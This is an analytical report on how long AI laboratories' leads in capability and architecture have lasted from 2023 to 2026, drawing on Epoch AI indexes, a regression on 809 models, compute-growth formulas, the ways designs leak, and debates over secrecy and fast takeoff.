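For the three designs that outside developers have adopted, the median lag is five months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method for censored data, also takes into account the designs that nobody has copied. Five of the seven designs reached the fourth month without an outside adopter, and one of them was adopted that month. Three reached the fifth month without one, and one of those was adopted then. The estimated share still uncopied after five months is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 per cent, so the median is above five months. The only later adoption in the table came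 at ten months, which makes the estimated median ten months.

Seven cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and changing one start date can change the result substantially. Measuring KDA's lag from Kimi K3, its first demonstration at scale, reduces that lag from ten months to one and the corrected median from ten months to five. A single new release with V4's compressed attention would also change the estimate.

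## How long leads in capability lasted, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 led in capability for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. By 2026 another company usually matched the leading model within about two months, while open-weight models took four to seven months on most measures. These figures count a rival as having caught up when it matched the leader's capability, whatever design it used.

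### How the ECI turns test scores into months

No single benchmark covers the whole period. The models of 2023 score close to zero on the hardest current tests, and current models get almost everything right on the tests of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each one, which in its standard form is

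expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score half the marks. Epoch's software estimates *C*, *D* and *a* together from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard.

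Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 98 and 50 per cent. The ten-point difference in capability is easier to see on the hard test, where the scores differ by 38 percentage points rather than 10.

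The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. The set of benchmarks also changes, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more for the index in July.

A model's lag in months is the time since the best model in the world last stood at the same score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The best closed models had been at about 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. It was also 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, then the leader. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but hardly changed the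 lag in months.

### GPT-4's year in first place

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to catch up, about 14 months after GPT-4, if its one-point deficit is counted as a tie, as Epoch AI does.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret (unconfirmed reports describe a mixture of experts), but secrecy probably explains only part of that year-long lead. GPT-4's training run was also far larger than its rivals'. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months after GPT-4, used an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's total, and scored about six points lower. OpenAI was also not trying very hard to surpass GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues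 point out that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were meant to be cheaper and faster rather than more capable.

DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with only about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. A developer following a year later could therefore reach the same capability with much less compute, though it could not have done so in 2023.

### Seventeen changes of leader

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between Claude 3 Opus taking it and June 2026, and that the median model stayed first for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed first for a little over three months, the second-longest time.

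The seven-week figure applies to individual models, and much of the turnover took place within one company. The table lists the leaders from August 2025, based on the scores Epoch AI published with its analysis. The last column gives the capability lag.

| Leading model | Developer | Released | ECI | Days in the lead | Days until another developer matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | 103 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
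| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | 42 | 42 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 23 | 23 (GPT-5.2) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | 56 | 56 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 28 | 70 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 49 | 84 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | Still first in this table | 47 (Claude Fable 5, 0.3 points short) |

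OpenAI was in first place for all but 23 days of the ten months from August 2025 to early June 2026, but a rival matched each of its models within three and a half months. The median lag in the last column is 56 days. OpenAI stayed ahead by releasing a better model before or soon after rivals caught up. It had done much the same with its first reasoning models. On the ECI, o1-mini and o1-preview took the lead in September 2024 and o1 followed in December, keeping OpenAI first for about six months.

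Leads are short partly because developers release models often. In the period that Cloutier and colleagues call agentic, which begins with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 and 120 days in the two earlier periods. If a company divides a year's progress into seven releases, each of its leading models will stay on top for only about seven weeks, even if its rivals are no closer than before.

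The order of the leaders is also less certain than it looks in the table, and the count of 17 could easily have been 15 or 19. The uncertainty intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 (158.2 to 169.2) overlap almost entirely. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Fable 5 first by 161 to 160, Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, but in the table above GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led for two weeks in February and March on the scores Epoch gave in May, but it never led on the scores above.

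Newer models had displaced all of these by autumn. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes its own index, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta ranked third among developers.

### The lag of open-weight models

The lag of open-weight models shows how long a level of performance is available only from companies that keep their weights closed. Epoch AI put the average lag at 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned when o1-mini came out.

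Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points (interval 7 to 11 points) from January to May 2026. The increase from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The new figure is well inside the old interval, and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

Four months is also a low estimate of the average lag. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch counted the leader as significantly better only if it won more than 95 per cent of comparisons between resampled sets of benchmark results. An open model with few or erratic results is hard to distinguish from stronger ones, which shortens its measured lag. When Epoch compared the scores directly, the average rose to six months.

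Open models lag the frontier by four months, but they could take longer than that to reach its current level. Epoch notes that the 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open developer that improves at OpenAI's pace would need about that long to reach the current frontier.

Other researchers have used different tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page, yaroslavvb (2026) measured how long each open model came after the earliest closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. Cloutier and colleagues measured the lag between chosen pairs of models on programming, web research and other agent tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier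 cyber performance from just four months ago* covers an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and an earlier Decoder article covers one from Lyptus Research based on 291 hacking tasks.

| Period | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | ECI, average | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Jan to May 2026 | ECI, average | 4, or 6 on plain scores | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | Length of hacking task completed | 5.7 | The Decoder |
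| Jun 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index, GLM-5.2 after GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Jul 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 | The Decoder |
| Aug 2026 | Agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 after Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Aug 2026 | Agent tasks, GLM-5.2 after GPT-5.2 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Sep 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2026 | Hacking version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

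### Why the figures differ

A model's measured lag can depend more on the choice of tests than on the model. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was 3.5 months behind the first closed models to reach its level, o1-mini and o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues scored it 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o and called that a match, which puts it 7.5 months behind. On Artificial Analysis' index it matched Claude 3 Opus, and yaroslavvb gives a lag of 9.8 months, the longest on that page. That index uses the hard tests of 2026, many of them agent tasks that hardly anyone was training models for in 2024.

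The measured lag also depends on which closed model is the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts date useful agents from its release. But Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier and scores almost four points higher on the ECI, so an open model could pass Opus 4.5 without reaching the frontier of November 2025. The choice also affects the article's main claim, that open models catch up twice as fast in each period as in the one before, for which three periods are weak evidence anyway. The lag behind Opus 4.5 is 4.8 months, a little over half of the 8.5 months in the reasoning period. The lag behind GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the article's own tests, is six months, or about 70% of the earlier figure.

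Public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the published questions, and Epoch AI says there is evidence that open developers do this more aggressively. An informal tally of 17 benchmarks in 2026 measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it, usually in steps of five percentage points. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

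Part of that difference may have causes other than training for the test. Some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host lowers a model's scores. The private benchmarks also include all the abstract reasoning tests in the tally. Still, the lag on both sets of benchmarks was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 and has grown since, so it is less likely that a few odd tests produced the result.

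One large advance has lengthened leads in hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A rival improving at the usual rate needs about seven extra months to catch up. AISI described the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it had seen. Its estimate of the lag had nevertheless fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities are available without safeguards.

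The lag is hardest to estimate for Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues write that it may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so on that evidence the lag had shrunk to five weeks. But Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. In October, Epoch AI named GLM-5.3, not K3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The five-week figure is therefore best read as the lag on one set of mostly public tests.

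### A regression on 809 models

Leads could be short because companies have few secrets that others lack, or because the secrets they have matter little compared with computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure both. The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. They then fitted the equation

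ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is known as the log-odds. It is zero at a score of 50 per cent and, unlike a percentage, has no upper limit. On the right, β₀ is a constant and the other terms divide the score among four causes:

- c is training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per token, and β is the value of a tenfold increase in it.
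- δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in. It stands for progress that all developers share.
- ν depends only on the developer, and is what the title calls secret sauce.
- ε is whatever remains, and so belongs to the individual model.

The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute should raise the log-odds of a model that scores 50 per cent from 0 to 0.79, for a new score of 69 per cent. Any other term of size x has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(x/β). Between the first period and the last, δ rose by 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

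Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 61 times as much. The most efficient developers tended to make small models, though this pattern was not statistically significant. Even among models from the same developer and period, efficiency at the 90th percentile was 41 times that at the 10th.

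Compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. The score rose from 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5. They break down this gain as follows.

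| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute, up about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (figures rounded) | +2.5 |

They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that proprietary methods mostly help developers make small models cheaply. If so, a secret architecture would do little to help a laboratory lead in capability.

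### How far the study supports that reading

Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴. V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as it uses for each token, so they almost certainly counted every expert rather than only the active ones. This makes the benefit of the mixture-of-experts design look like extra compute.

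The effect on the result can be large. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the closed models whose size they had taken from outside estimates, V3 became the best model of the last period. Its score of 73.2 per cent is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds, and they attribute 1.5 of that, or about four-fifths, to compute. By Epoch's figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which would explain 0.5 of the gain, or roughly a quarter. This correction is rough, because recounting compute for every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, but with it compute no longer explains most of the gain for the best open model in the data.

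The result for GPT-4.5 would largely hold even if the estimate of its compute were far too high. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and the study's figure comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That size implies 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's tentative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4. If the true compute is a tenth of that, it still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5. GPT-4.5 was unusually large and did less well than its compute would predict, which is why the model term in the table is negative. The result is good evidence that a company can reach the top score by using more compute, but weak evidence that companies usually reach it that way.

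The regression provides very little information about the leading closed laboratories. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the 95 per cent confidence interval includes both no advantage over small developers and an advantage equivalent to several hundred times the compute. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. The conversion into compute is also sensitive to β, which appears in the exponent. For the larger half of the main developers' models, β is 0.47 rather than 0.79, which makes an advantage of 0.8 in log-odds equivalent to 52 times the compute instead of 10 times.

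The factors for small models have a different weakness. The sample contains many variants of the same networks, and 770 of the entries from Hugging Face's leaderboard derive from only 211 base models. The study's example of falling compute requirements is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which passed a score of 15 per cent with a fiftieth of the compute that Google's Flan-UL2 had used. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the remainder to imitate the original. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the reduction.

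The developer term includes distillation of this kind, along with better data, fine-tuning and good engineering, all of which Mertens and colleagues list. None of their figures isolates architecture, and a design that everyone adopts counts as shared progress whoever invented it. Oddly, the shared term reaches 0.70 in the period from late 2023 to mid-2024 and then stops rising, which would mean that the field as a whole learned nothing useful in the year DeepSeek-V3 came out. Overcounting the newer models' compute could produce that pattern.

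The main result also rests on one multiple-choice exam. A second analysis using competition mathematics gave similar results, though the developer mattered somewhat more and shared progress was worth 11 times the compute. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, but scale remained the largest factor. The data stop in March 2025, so they cover none of the sparse and linear attention models that followed. The study shows that large differences in compute usually outweigh everything else. It leaves open whether a method can determine which company leads when their compute is similar.

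### Delayed releases and unknown designs

Capability lags are measured between release dates, so they are distorted when the leader delays releasing a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The lag between two releases equals the time between the ends of the two training runs, plus the follower's delay before release, minus the leader's. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. A rival that finished training an equally good model a year after OpenAI, and released it two months later, would have appeared to be only seven months behind.

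Such delays continued. Cloutier and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. On that assumption, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Developers never release some models. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too short partly because closed laboratories hold back some of their strongest models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Public indexes cannot measure how far ahead those models are.

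The dates also don't show which designs the models used. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in the lead, but Anthropic has not published its architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether it matched OpenAI's design or used a different one. The ECI doesn't measure the memory saved by designs such as DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention. V4-Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scores 149.7 to K2.6's 151.4 in Epoch AI's later table, although Moonshot's models before and after K2.6 still used DeepSeek-V3's attention.

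## How long one laboratory could keep an architectural lead

A better architecture lets a laboratory reach a given capability with less computation. Rivals without the design can reach the same capability with more computation or with better data and training methods. How long the lead lasts therefore depends on how much computation the design saves, how fast rivals add computing power, and how soon they copy the design or find an equivalent.

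### A formula for the lead

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement without the innovation. Call this factor m. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data, and g is the factor by which a rival's effective compute grows in a year. Suppose a rival is level with the leader apart from the new design. After t years it has gᵗ times as much effective compute, so it reaches the level the leader has demonstrated when gᵗ = m, or

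t = ln(m) / ln(g)

If a design improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and a rival's compute grows fivefold a year, the rival can catch up through compute growth alone in about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. A dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier.

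Software progress is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their central values range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 20 a year. His own guess is 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 9 a year for the models with the most efficient algorithms. The table shows the lead in months for several growth rates.

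| Source of the rival's growth | g | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips on a fixed budget | 1.49 | 33 | 69 | 139 |
| Compute growing in line with chip sales | 2.5 | 14 | 30 | 60 |
| Compute growing at the recent frontier rate | 5 | 8 | 17 | 34 |
| The same, with software improving 3 times a year | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, with software improving 10 times a year | 50 | 3 | 7 | 14 |

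The times in the last two rows are probably too short for a rival that copies nothing, because estimates of software progress include gains from designs that developers took from one another. The formula also assumes that the leader and the rival start with equal compute. If the rival has ten times as much, a design that makes the leader's compute ten times as effective gives the leader no lead in capability.

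As a rough check, consider reasoning models. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. At the growth rates in the last three rows, rivals would have needed 7 to 17 months to match that gain through growth alone. DeepSeek released R1 only 4.3 months after o1-preview because it had a similar method of its own.

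The leader also keeps improving. If both companies grow fivefold a year, the rival reaches each of the leader's levels 17 months late, and the delay stays the same as long as only the leader has the design. The gap closes when the rival copies the design, finds something as good, or grows faster than the leader.

Growth in training compute could also slow, which would lengthen every lead in the table. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year to that growth, and expects runs to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Without that factor, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and the lead from a design worth ten times the compute would rise from 17 months to 22.

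### Where past gains came from

Designs worth 10 or 100 times the compute appear to be rare. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a few came close to 2. The savings also overlapped. Together with the change from the LSTM, the usual recurrent network before the transformer, the innovations cut compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate results predicted 21.7.

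They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to an early form of the transformer was worth a factor of 352. DeepMind's later correction to the balance between model size and training text, made with Chinchilla, was worth another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted was worth a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the three gives about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up 88 per cent of the total.

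The study extrapolates very far from its experiments. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the LSTM results stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the training runs of 2023. A slightly different slope would greatly change the factor of 352. An online reply to a post that relied on the study, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study tested six innovations out of more than 40. It left out DeepSeek's small experts and the Muon optimiser, which the reply credits with a factor of about 2.

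Other evidence suggests that changes to the model have saved little compute since the transformer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using published designs and public datasets from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have cut compute needs by at most a factor of ten since 2018, though he notes that he has never trained a language model.

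These factors leave out much of what architecture is for. Patel and Han think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it kept big training runs stable and made long texts practical to process. Their small models could not show this benefit or the value of a smaller KV cache.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements that multiply compute efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. If rivals increase their training compute fivefold a year, they would match these gains in about six weeks, five months and 17 months respectively. The lead from most new designs could therefore disappear within one or two model releases, even if nobody copies them.

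If a future design were as important as the transformer, with a 352-fold advantage, a rival would need 44 months to offset it by increasing compute fivefold a year, or 26 months by increasing it fifteenfold a year. According to Ho, the transformer's advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each fivefold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage, so a rival that stayed with the old design would fall further behind every year.

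Google published the transformer, the most valuable architecture in the field's recent history, in June 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later. Because Google had made the design public, the case is little help in estimating how long an equally valuable architecture would stay secret.

Rivals might also see such a design and fail to recognise its value. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small-scale test. Small tests often mislead in the other direction too. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Both the laboratory that developed a design and a rival that hears about it may therefore need a very large training run to be convinced of its value.

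### How a secret gets out

Rivals learned of nearly every design whose adoption lag has been measured through the easiest route, a paper or downloadable weights. If a laboratory publishes neither, departing staff can still take what they know to a rival, including which ideas failed. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on ChatGPT and o1, and Meta made him chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Meta released Muse Spark about nine months later, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from what the new staff already knew.

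Some departures lead to lawsuits. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he took a job at OpenAI. Proven thefts are rarer, but in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he stole described the chips and software of Google's data centres, so they would have helped a rival train large models, but they did not contain a new architecture.

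An architecture is easier to steal than a trained model. Weights can fill terabytes, and a company can watch for such a large transfer. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which someone could memorise. Small accidents can also reveal a design. Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, outsiders found a settings file on Hugging Face that listed the model's layers and experts.

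Distillation has caused the most public disputes. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress. Outsiders cannot check how much of this material the companies used in training, or how much it helped.

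Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. But the technique mainly helps a follower approach the performance of an existing model, and the leader keeps any cost advantage from its architecture. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, which a laboratory can deny by using its best model only internally.

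A rival may also invent the design independently. In February 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot published papers on sparse attention within days of each other. Both designs divided the earlier text into blocks and applied attention only to the blocks the model selected. Either company would have gained almost nothing by keeping its version secret.

### What holds rivals back

A rival that knows the design still needs the compute to use it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained most from new algorithms, because the largest gains grow with scale. If a small laboratory copied an architecture as important as the transformer on the day of its release, it might get a tenth of the benefit that a large one would.

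Several companies could probably find the compute to match a rival's architecture. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, and a rich company could redirect it to a promising design. But the leaders' share may grow considerably within a few years. Their growth would then depend on chip production, and their rivals would have less spare capacity to draw on.

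How much a copier gains from a new architecture depends on its engineering skill. Byrnes guesses that software optimised for a particular set of processors can train a model about 20 times faster than a hasty first version, and still three times faster than a version that has had months of work. A rival that copies a design offering a tenfold gain, but runs it at a third of the leader's efficiency, gains only about threefold.

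The rival's processors may also be poorly suited to the design, as Zhipu found when it adapted DeepSeek's attention to Chinese chips. American export restrictions make this more likely because they stop Chinese laboratories from buying the processors many designs were made for. DeepSeek works within such limits too, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes in discussing leaked minutes of the founder's remarks.

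Leading laboratories have also begun to restrict what they publish, as Cottier predicted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such an embargo would have more than doubled the five months Zhipu took to follow DeepSeek's sparse attention, but it delays rivals less when they are about to invent the design themselves.

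In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reports that one of Meta's stated reasons was that other laboratories had used Llama's architecture without permission. That explains only part of the decision at best, because much of Llama's architecture came from papers by Google, and anyone could have built the same network from those. Withholding the weights does protect whatever is new in Muse Spark, and it stops rivals from starting with parameters that Meta paid to train.

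### Aschenbrenner and Liang on secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding algorithms in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness (2024). He wrote that open models were fairly good in 2024 because the basic ideas had been public until a few years before, but that the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing. With algorithms improving about threefold a year, he expected the American laboratories to build up private advances worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, unless these leaked. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. He has since used his forecasts as the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

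He also thinks laboratories can keep the secrets. Thousands of people had access to them when he wrote, but perhaps only a few dozen at each laboratory needed the details of any one advance, so a company could vet and monitor those few dozen people. Trading firms, for example, keep their advantage even though an employee could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation.

By 2026 no advantage of 10 to 100 times in effective compute was visible. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on most measures. If effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, that delay corresponds to a gap of 2.5 to 4.9 times (15^(4/12) to 15^(7/12)). If growth could be anywhere from 5 to 50 times a year, the range widens to between 1.7 and 10. The gap includes all the differences between open and closed developers, including the closed companies' greater spending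 on compute. Distillation, training aimed at benchmarks and unreleased models may all make it look smaller than it is.

Aschenbrenner also expected a small gap if the secrets leaked. The public record is not enough to distinguish leaks from independent invention, though there is good evidence that rivals had already been working on the method behind reasoning models. GPT-4 is harder to reconcile with his view, because rivals matched it within about a year even though OpenAI kept its design secret.

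An interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whether competitors would quickly copy the company's new attention design, MLA. The interview first appeared in Chinese in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In the translation published by MR Online, Liang replied that "closed-source moats are fleeting" in disruptive technology, and that OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned things on the job that a paper doesn't convey.

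The history of MLA supports him. Other developers took 14 months to release a very large open-weight model with the design, so publishing it did DeepSeek little harm. DeepSeek also replaced its sparse attention when only Zhipu was known to have adopted it. A company that can keep replacing its designs this quickly doesn't depend much on any one secret. But "fleeting" is too strong a word for GPT-4's lead, which lasted a year, long enough for OpenAI to win customers and raise money.

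Liang and Aschenbrenner disagree less than it seems, because they have advances of different sizes in mind. Against a rival growing fivefold a year, perfect secrecy gains about five months for a design worth a factor of 2 and almost three years for one worth a factor of 100. Liang is probably right about the kind of design that laboratories have found since the transformer. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only for a much larger advance, or for a long series of small advances that all stay secret, and there is no public example of either.

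### Could one project outrun everyone else?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a related question in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson expected machine intelligence to come from many small improvements. He thought projects would buy, share or imitate one another's work, and that any project working alone would fall behind those that exchanged ideas. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough, and that a project that had them could build a system that improved itself faster than the insights spread. He also thought parts made for one kind of AI might be useless in another.

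Language models have mostly developed as Hanson expected. Components move between projects with different designs; Zhipu, for example, has used attention mechanisms from both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Yudkowsky was closer on where the gains come from, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that one change of architecture outweighed everything else. But that change still needed enormous computers to show its full value, and the project that discovered it published it. Yudkowsky's central claim was about a system that improves itself, and there is no complete example of that so far.

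Byrnes accepts much of this history but thinks it will not apply to the next kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new approach, closer to how the human brain works, will eventually replace language models. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A system that learns without imitation would have to build up to human understanding, so it would look unimpressive for years. By the time it could do anything striking, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He guesses that they would then need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost everything, and that this could take anywhere from no time to two years.

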